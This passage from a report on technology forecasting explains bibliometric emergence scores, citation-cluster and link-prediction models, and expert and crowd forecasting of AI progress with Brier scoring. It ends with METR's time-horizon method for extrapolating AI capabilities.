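A compares the end of the active period with its beginning, R compares the last two years with the two before, and S is the slope from the middle year to the last.

Take an invented subject with 100 papers every year. One paper in the base period contains the term, and in the seven active years 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 papers contain it. The square root of 100 is 10, so:

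A = 16/30 − 2/30 = 0.47

R = 10 × (13/20 − 5/20) = 4.0

S = 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) / 3 = 2.0

Score = 0.93 + 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.9

The printed formula for A lacks the factor of 10 that R and S have. If this is a misprint, the corrected score is 15.3. With or without that factor, the score is far above the cut-off of 1.77, the square root of pi. Porter and colleagues wanted a cut-off between 1.5 and 2 and say that pi has no special significance. The steady term with ten records a year would score zero in this subject.

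Dividing by the square root of N rather than N favours terms in growing fields. If a term stays in 10% of papers while the yearly total grows from 100 to 400 between years 4 and 7, S alone comes to 3.3.

To validate the score, the team checked how many records contained each term in the three years after the scoring period. High-scoring terms were much more common than low-scoring ones, but they had been more common beforehand too:

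| Subject and score | Average records per term, three years before | Three years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data, above 2 | 120.9 | 208.7 | 1.7 |
| Big data, below 0 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells, above 2 | 48.2 | 149.7 | 3.1 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells, below 0 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 2.6 |
| Non-linear programming, above 2 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| Non-linear programming, below 0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

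The ratios in the last column, calculated from the team's averages, are a fairer test of foresight. High-scoring terms grew slightly faster in the first two subjects and more slowly in non-linear programming, a branch of applied mathematics. The score mainly identified terms that were already popular.

It also lets through some noise, such as "novel approach" and "model results", which are among the ten highest-scoring terms in non-linear programming. Porter and colleagues recommend showing the list to specialists, and they trust the score more for finding the organisations and countries that work on new topics than for finding the terms themselves.

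### Groups of papers that cite one another

Searching by keyword requires knowing the right words. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that keyword queries take a lot of time to maintain and can become outdated. The alternative is to let software group papers that cite one another unusually often, and to name the groups afterwards.

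Klavans and colleagues sorted about 39 million Scopus documents into some 92,000 such groups, which they call research communities. They then tried to predict which communities would have "exceptional growth" over three years. A community qualifies if its share of all publications grows by more than 8% a year, counted from its earlier peak so that a mere recovery does not qualify. Their score combines four indicators, each put on a common scale:

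Score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × vitality + 0.100 × change in references + 0.113 × top journals

"Stage" is high if the community's share is at its peak now, and "vitality" is high if most of its papers are recent. "Change in references" is high if its authors cite newer work than they used to, and "top journals" depends on the number of papers in 250 leading journals. Research on software-defined networks had values of 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12 in 2014, which gave it a score of 3.80, the highest in computing. The community's share then grew by 45.9% a year. Eight of the ten computing communities with the highest scores in 2014 had exceptional growth.

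The natural baseline is the share of communities that grew exceptionally, because someone who picked at random would have that precision. These are results for 2014, for communities with at least 20 papers that year:

| Field | Share that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| Computing | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
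| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Politics, law and economics | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% |

In computing, the flags were about eight times as precise as random picks. Six of the nine fields in the study met the FUSE standard. But when the team included communities with fewer than 20 papers, overall accuracy fell below the standard in every year. This matters for finding emerging research because new topics usually start small.

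The test was also easier than real forecasting. The team set the number of flags at 1.5 times the number of communities that actually grew, a number nobody can know in advance. They fitted the formula's four weights to forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results come partly from the data used to fit it.

CSET later used a model of the same kind in its Map of Science, a public tool. The tool draws on more than 287 million articles in nearly 92,000 clusters, according to *Research Cluster Dataset* from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). In practice, only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to have extreme growth, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In ETO's more recent data, just under 9% of clusters had extreme growth. If the share was similar while the old model was running, a flagged cluster was hardly more likely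 to have extreme growth than one picked at random.

ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports large gains in predictive power. It trained the network on forecasts made from 2015 to 2022 and tested it on a held-out fifth of the clusters. Those clusters come from the same years as the training data, so the test doesn't measure how well the network will forecast when a change affects all of science at once. The network's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 use data up to the end of 2025, and ETO will be able to check them in 2029.

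### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

A network of concepts shows more detail than clusters of papers. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers published from 1992 to 2020. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper, which gave nearly 18 million links. They then set a competition in which programs received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and had to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked by 2021.

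Each program's score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen pair of concepts that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best programs reached 0.93 for predicting a first link and more than 0.995 for predicting links that at least three papers would make. Programs that used hand-picked features, such as the number of neighbours that two concepts share, beat those that learned everything from the raw network.

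The programs would be less useful in practice than these scores suggest, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked. A program with an AUC of 0.93 might flag 85% of the pairs that become linked and 15% of those that do not. If 1% of 10 million pairs become linked, the program would produce 85,000 correct flags and almost 1.5 million false ones, a precision of about 5%. Precision would be higher among the top-ranked pairs.

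The forecasts also benefited from hindsight, because Krenn and colleagues drew their list of concepts from all papers up to 2020. A forecast "from 2016" could therefore include concepts that nobody had named in 2016. A link shows only that somebody mentioned two concepts together. A later paper, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), tries to predict which combinations will matter and reports an AUC of 0.948 on data from 2019, but it measures impact by citations.

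### Dstl's filter and scanners that use language models

Dstl, the UK defence laboratory, uses software for the more practical task of choosing which articles its analysts should read. Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a case study from the UK government's network of analysts, reports that Dstl's analysts used to review up to 800 articles a month, of which about 1% gave them something to act on. The software now filters more than 300,000 articles a month, and up to 40% of those that reach an analyst are useful.

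Dstl's team first groups millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics by the words they share. The team then looks for papers with only weak links to the rest, since an unusual paper may contain new research, and filters by date and by more than 200 key phrases. Finally, language models assess the documents against a list of criteria. Chase, Serpa and colleagues (2022), US Navy researchers and contractors, use a similar topic grouping and estimate a growth rate for each topic.

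An analyst used to read 100 articles to find a useful one, and at the best new rate reads two or three. That is a real gain even if the filter reaches "up to 40%" only in a good month. But the gain is in precision, and Dstl's own analysts judged which articles were useful when they read them. The case study doesn't give the number of useful articles the filter discards or the number of hits that turned out to be important, and it is a celebratory account of an entry that won a government award in 2025.

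Few other organisations have published results for scanners built on language models. These scanners are hard to test on old papers because the model's training data may show which ones became famous. For example, a model trained in 2025 could use this information to pick the most promising papers of 2017. A fair test requires a model whose training data end before the papers appeared, or a wait of several years to see how its picks from new papers turn out.

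### What a count of papers leaves out

Nearly all of these tools predict attention, meaning how often people will use a term, join a topic or combine two ideas. Funding or fashion can increase attention without any technical advance.

The U.S. Army counted 44,806 papers on AI and autonomous systems in 2014 and about 56,000 in 2018, a rise of 25%, or less than 6% a year. By the same method, papers on food and water security also rose by about 25%, and papers on resilient cities by 44%. In those four years, programs overtook the best human players at Go, and researchers introduced the transformer and the first GPT model, but a reader with only the paper counts would have concluded that AI was an average field.

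The choice of database also greatly affects measured growth. The Army counted journal articles and conference papers in Scopus. Krenn and colleagues counted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and found that the monthly number doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, the number would grow about fourfold in four years, compared with the Army's 25% increase. Much of the growth was evidently in machine learning and in preprints, and the Army's broad category of published work diluted it.

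Both counts give every paper the same weight, and neither measures how well a system works or how much compute it needed. They also miss research that companies choose not to publish.

Counts of granted patents by filing date are incomplete for recent years, because an application often takes two years or more to be granted. In a March 2019 report, the U.S. Army says that American inventors' patents fell between 2014 and 2018 by about 47% in materials and manufacturing, 50% in food and water security, 46% in biomedicine and 45% in synthetic biology. It suggests that companies had begun to prefer fewer, better patents and to rely more on trade secrets, but such similar falls in four unrelated fields look more like missing data. The Army counted only granted patents, and if it sorted them by filing date, most of the applications filed in 2018 could not yet have been included.

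### When would these tools have flagged the transformer?

The transformer is a good test because the paper that introduced it was public from the start. "Attention Is All You Need", a June 2017 paper by Google researchers, proposed a translation system that relied entirely on attention, a calculation of how relevant each word is to every other word. The system did not use recurrence, the usual technique at the time, which processes a sentence one word after another.

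A system like ARBITER would have had trouble with the name "transformer" because the word had long been common in patents for electrical equipment. Patent offices also normally keep applications secret for 18 months. If Google filed an application at about the time of the paper, it would not have appeared in patent searches before late 2018.

An analyst using the emergence score could have searched for papers on language processing, where "transformer" rarely means the electrical device. Suppose this search returned 1,000 papers a year, of which 5 mentioned transformers in 2017 and 60 in 2018. R alone would then have been about 10 at the end of 2018, far above the cut-off. But the persistence test requires a term to appear in three different years, so "transformer" could not have qualified before 2019.

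One forecast based on citation clusters can be checked, because Klavans and colleagues published the ten highest-scoring AI communities from their 2018 data. Generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing fake images, came first, and the list also includes image captioning, hate speech detection and word embedding (representing words as lists of numbers). Transformers and language models appear in none of the labels. Transformer papers may have been in the word embedding community, or in one on machine translation further down the list. If so, the forecast was right that the community would grow, but readers could not have learned why from it.

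Under its current rules, the Map of Science would have taken longer to give transformers their own cluster. According to ETO, only articles more than 1,000 days old can help define a cluster, and clusters with fewer than 50 such articles are dissolved into others. The transformer paper passed that age in March 2020. If the fiftieth paper on transformers appeared in early 2018, the subject could have had its own cluster in late 2020, provided that CSET redrew its clusters then. CSET redraws them only every few years, and in between, the software adds new papers to old clusters.

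A link predictor would probably have missed the new idea in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which was to leave recurrence out. Researchers had already combined attention, neural networks and translation in 2014, and removing a component creates no new link between concepts.

Only a filter that assesses papers one at a time, as Dstl's does, could have picked out the transformer paper in its first month. The abstract reported better translations after less training, which would have counted in its favour. But many other machine learning abstracts that year also claimed record results, and the filter would have had to rank this one above them without any citations.

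The indicators would thus have flagged transformers between 2019 and 2021, two to four years after the paper. Specialists knew long before that, but for a government office with no specialists, a flag in 2019 or 2020 would still have been useful, coming two or three years before ChatGPT. However, it would have indicated only that more researchers were about to write about transformers. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but was more than 100 times as large, and most of its new abilities came from that increase in size. A count of papers doesn't reflect such an increase, because each model adds one paper whatever its size. To judge what a larger transformer could do, an analyst would have had to ask people who worked on them or look at the models' test results.

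## Collecting and scoring expert and crowd forecasts

People who work on a technology often notice a promising result long before it affects publication counts, so analysts also ask them what they expect. Good surveys and tournaments ask for the probability that something will happen by a given date, so that organisers can check the forecasts later. The US government has used several such systems. Enough AI forecasts have now come due to show how accurate they were.

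### Writing a question that can be settled

Tournament organisers avoid vague claims by asking about an observable event and setting a deadline. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of more than 100 books and articles for the think tank fp21, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Organisers can score a forecast of whether more than 100,000 people will die in the war in 2024, but not an answer to the general question of what will happen in it.

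Officials mostly care about bigger questions than this. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind the Map of Science, tried to address such questions through a public forecasting website called Foretell. The team wrote three scenarios for 2025, one of which combined rising tension between the United States and China with a booming AI industry. They listed nearer-term developments that would point to each scenario, then chose statistics to track each development. The statistics for rising tension covered trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. In a later trial, CSET interviewed stakeholders and broke down a question about the Pentagon's future relationship with Silicon Valley in the same way.

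A forecasting question about AI must also be specific enough to score. Suppose a minister asked in 2022 whether AI would soon reason like a gifted mathematician. One observable part of this ability is performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six new problems. An organiser could ask, "Will an AI system achieve a gold-medal score at the Olympiad by the end of 2025?" The organiser would still have to decide whether people may translate the problems into formal logic for the system, how long it may run, and who must mark its answers. The marking rule could have mattered, because both Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level scores in July 2025. The Olympiad's markers had graded only DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had asked former medallists to grade its own.

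A "yes" would answer only part of the minister's question, because Olympiad problems have solutions a person can find in a few hours, and research problems may not.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters had given the Olympiad question these probabilities in 2022: 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%, and the ordinary mean is 21.4%. The median ignores how far out the extreme answers are, so it would stay at 10% even if the highest answer rose from 60% to 99%.

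A third method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The five forecasts have log-odds of −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41, with a mean of −1.90. The organiser converts this back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) = 13.1%

On this scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% is as wide as the gap between 9% and 50%. This suits rare events, where a tenfold difference in probability is a serious disagreement. But a single answer of 0% makes the average minus infinity, so organisers have to cap extreme answers.

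Some organisers then multiply the mean log-odds by a number above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. They reason that forecasters who each have different evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. With a factor of 1.5, the Olympiad forecast drops from 13.1% to 5.5%. If all five people had read the same news, there would be no extra evidence to justify the more confident forecast.

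### Scoring them

Organisers most often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions it is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For the Olympiad question, the three methods of combining give these results:

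| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mean of log-odds | 13.1% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 21.4% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The mean did best only because the answer was "yes" and it was the highest number. It takes dozens of questions to tell a good method or forecaster from a lucky one.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they report 10% instead, they can expect 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse.

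Raw scores can't fairly compare people who answered different questions, since some questions are much easier than others. Organisers therefore often compare each forecaster with others on the same question. Some also rescale the scores for readers. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, introduced a Brier Index in March 2026 that gives coin-flip guessing 50% and perfect foresight 100%, without changing the rankings.

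### Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

In October 2020 Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant subjects. To find out where this crowd expected a break with the past, Page and colleagues compared its forecast for each statistic with a projection from historical data. The crowd expected US trade with China to total $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The team divided this gap by the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. The other three statistics for US–China tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0. The average of all four was 0.6, which the team took as a sign that tension was rising faster than in the past.

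Trade exceeded $650 billion in 2021 rather than falling, according to the US Census Bureau, and was close to the historical projection of $647 billion. The crowd was therefore wrong about the statistic. The statistic was also a poor guide to tension, since few observers would say that relations had improved. One example is not enough to reject the method, and CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* reports encouraging early results from the first 16 questions of this kind to resolve, though 16 is a small number. Anyone who uses such an index has to trust both the forecast and the choice of statistic.

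CSET reports that in January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions. INFER was based at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the intelligence agencies. *About INFER*, from the policy research organisation RAND, lists three services for government: early warning of threats, risk assessment, and advice on where to put resources. RAND began rebranding the platform in February 2024 and launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September (RAND, 2024).

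Anyone could join the platform, and RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* describes participants from across the United States and more than a dozen other countries. RAND also recruited "pro forecasters" from the users it judged best on accuracy and participation over the previous year, and paid them for ten hours' work a month.

RAND has since ended the programme and left a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, of which the organisers scored 298. Researchers can still study each question, its outcome and how the crowd's forecast changed, but US officials can no longer put new questions to this crowd.

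ARLIS reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that several intelligence agencies, including some in the UK, have run crowd forecasts among their own analysts. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists urges US intelligence to resume its work on crowd forecasting as a complement to ordinary analysis. Accuracy will not be enough, because policymakers often ignore predictions, as fp21 warns.

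### Metaculus, AI Impacts and the LEAP panel

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can register and forecast, so its crowd consists of people who enjoy forecasting. It combines their forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Outside organisations can commission questions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

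*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a study of a multi-year forecasting tournament, found that small crowds of proven forecasters beat larger, less select ones. It found no statistically significant difference between prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, and polls of forecasters working in teams.

AI bots now compete on Metaculus as well. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the gap as statistically insignificant. Bots make it easier to keep hundreds of forecasts up to date, but they draw on much the same public material as people do.

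AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The U.S. Army's garbled forecast about Go came from the project's 2016 survey. The 2023 survey received replies from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. The respondents know the field, but most have no forecasting record, and nobody scores them individually.

Respondents' answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the organisers asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks. A policymaker who sees only one of them would not know that a small change of wording could move it by 69 years.

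The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more selective and asks the same people repeatedly over three years. It includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, some of whom earned the title in a geopolitical tournament funded by IARPA. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median forecast.

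LEAP's organisers have had trouble with wording too. To settle a vague question, such as whether progress has been "rapid", they sometimes ask panelists to predict what share of the panel will later say so. An answer of 25% then means that the forecaster expects a quarter of the panel to say progress was rapid, not that rapid progress has a 25% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported such answers as ordinary probabilities and corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

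### How well forecasters have predicted AI

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a company whose forecasters compete for prize money. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. Hypermind's crowd predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025. On the day the first forecast came due in June 2022, Google researchers released Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%, about the score the crowd had predicted for three years later.

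Two of the four results that year, MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. Low pay may have contributed, because the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group roughly $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH, and its members thought a score of 50% fairly unlikely even for 2026.

Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the next round went better. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, near the middle of his own forecast and within Hypermind's range. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, then AI experts, then two groups of superforecasters. His ranking included his own forecasts and covered only two questions, but later results support his view that superforecasters were too pessimistic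 about AI.

The best of these later results come from a tournament that FRI ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. These are the average probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
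|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

As yes-or-no forecasts of Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Better language models improve all four results at once, so the four missed forecasts count as fewer than four separate failures.

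Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual participants, a large gain. Yet individuals did not beat simple rules that predict either no change or a continuation of the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit such rules, but the comparison still shows how much organisers need a baseline.

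Experts still underestimated AI progress three years later. In LEAP's fourth survey, from November and December 2025, experts forecast the best model's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that it would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

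A reader of the report pointed out that this score is 5 out of 15 problems. With so few problems, luck makes a large difference, and a plausible range for the model's true success rate is about 15% to 58%. The reader added that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had. FRI is right that the forecast was too low, because the forecasting question resolves on the best published score, but that score doesn't establish that coding ability made five years' progress in a few weeks.

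The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts in its spring 2026 survey forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The time horizon had nearly reached their forecasts before the survey closed.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. In Steinhardt's first round, the crowd expected models to classify 70.4% of deliberately distorted images correctly, and the best result was 66.6%. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon, but that analysis predates Minerva and GPT-4.

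Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025. Most had a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so one might expect their forecasts to be too high.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
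| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench and public concern and too low for several other questions, so the errors do not look like a general bias. They predicted benchmark results more accurately than FRI's 2022 participants, perhaps because they followed AI closely or because they only had to look one year ahead.

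FRI's tournament participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Making every technology forecast earlier in response to the AI results would have made these errors worse.

Some well-known forecasters have also moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2027 or 2028. In late 2025 he said his new estimate was "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in that 2025 scenario, which describes extremely fast progress. FRI found that among LEAP members who forecast AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026, the average forecast rose, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one level on a ten-level scale. Organisers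 want forecasters to update in this way, but it means quoted forecasts soon go out of date.

### Scoring forecasts that look decades ahead

Tournaments are too new to test forecasts over 20 or 30 years, so researchers have gone back to old predictions, most of which were not written to be scored.

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a US consulting firm, led a large study of this kind for the Pentagon in 2012. Her team searched published documents for predictions whose dates had passed, identified the event and date each one implied, and looked for evidence of whether and when the event had happened. They counted a prediction as a success if the date was off by no more than about 30% of the forecast's length, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2004 and 2016.

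Fye and colleagues, a team that included Mullins, published a related analysis in 2013. They compared nine features of forecasts and recorded how much interpretation each prediction had needed. Only two of the nine had a statistically significant effect on accuracy:

- **Method:** forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate than forecasts from qualitative ones.
- **Time span:** short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, even though a percentage margin allows more years of error for a longer forecast.

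Experts' predictions were more likely to come true eventually than those from other methods. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Predictions about computers and robots did better than others, but the team could not explain why.

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2018. They took predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked specialists to rate how far each had come true, with only open literature as evidence. The specialists did not find this restriction a serious handicap. They rated the predictions as highly accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons.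 However, specialists who know what happened may interpret vague predictions generously, and an army laboratory has some interest in finding that long-range forecasts are useful.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed this literature in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it was hard to learn much from. Many old predictions are too vague to judge, and even precise ones can be hard to check. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident prediction from a guess. The studies also usually had no baseline for separating skill from correct predictions that took none, such as that computers would be much faster in 20 years.

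His doubts especially weaken the finding about method. People use quantitative methods for quantities with a long series of data, and those quantities may be easier to predict by any method. To separate the effect of the method from the ease of the question, researchers would have to apply several methods to the same questions and wait decades for the results.

The shorter tournaments do not fill this gap. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, notes that evidence on crowd forecasts more than ten years ahead is especially limited. FRI found no clear relation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on risks by 2100. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects that agreement by 2050 if it happens, but there is no track record for judging how far to trust that date.

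### Can a crowd foresee progress it cannot see?

Most of the low forecasts for AI were low because forecasters failed to predict work that nobody had done yet, not because developers kept their work secret. When Hypermind's crowd made its first forecasts for MATH in August 2021, Google had not yet announced PaLM, the model on which it built Minerva, and no developer is known to have had a model that scored close to 50%. As far as anyone knows, no developer had a model capable of Olympiad gold in 2022 either. Access to every developer's computers might not have helped these forecasters much. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the model that overtook the coding forecast, on 11 December 2025, while LEAP's survey was still open.

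The MMLU question in the 2022 tournament was different because a few people already knew the result while others were forecasting it. In a comment under Steinhardt's article, one participant writes that he withdrew from the question, and from the same one on Hypermind, because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The superforecasters who stayed gave the eventual outcome a probability of 7.2%.

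Inside information can help more in forecasting AI capabilities than in forecasting geopolitics. A developer's employee who has seen an unreleased model's test score already knows the answer to a question about that score, or at least the lowest value the answer can take. A secret report about a foreign leader, by contrast, rarely reveals what the leader will do next year, and according to fp21, people with access to classified information forecast geopolitics no better than outsiders.

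LEAP recruits key technical staff at AI developers, who may know which methods are working even when they cannot mention a result. This should improve the panel's general judgement, but it helps much less with a specific secret, because the usual ways of combining forecasts dilute what a single person knows. If 99 people give an event a 10% chance and one insider gives it 95%, the median is still 10%, the mean is 10.9%, and averaging the log-odds gives 10.5%.

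In a prediction market, an insider could keep betting until the price moved. One commenter under Steinhardt's article welcomed such trading because it makes forecasts more accurate. Another replied that employees and outside testers have a duty to the company that trusted them with the information, and that anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not trade on it. Honest insiders will therefore stay out, as the participant with the GPT-4 result did, and the crowd will lose the people who know most about the question.

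Even a well-informed crowd would be forecasting publication as well as ability, because organisers need a public score to settle a benchmark question. Many forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking skills. The developers published them, which is one reason the forecast of 62% was too low. Readers can also misinterpret a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that some developer will reach a certain score in 2027 and a 50% chance that it would then publish the result. The correct answer to the benchmark question is 45%, but an official who took this as the probability that the ability will exist would underestimate it by half.

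## Extrapolating from public tests of AI models

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. Analysts can apply such a rule to AI without consulting forecasters. They plot past models' test results against release dates, fit a line and extend it. Choosing what to measure is the hard part. A percentage score can't rise steadily for years because it stops at 100%, so METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale with no fixed upper limit.

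### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. The paper found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four attempts per task. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR has no valid times and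 uses an expert's estimate instead.

Models then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group's running tracker, it gives each model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

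ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the rate at which its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero. At p = 80% it is ln(4), or 1.386. The two horizons that METR publishes are therefore:

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

A hypothetical model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or about 4.3 hours. On the same curve, it completes 78% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 52 minutes.

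The last step is a regression on release date, using the models that were at the frontier when they came out:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date in days)

The doubling time d is 1/b days, and the horizon grows each year by a factor of 2^(365/d).

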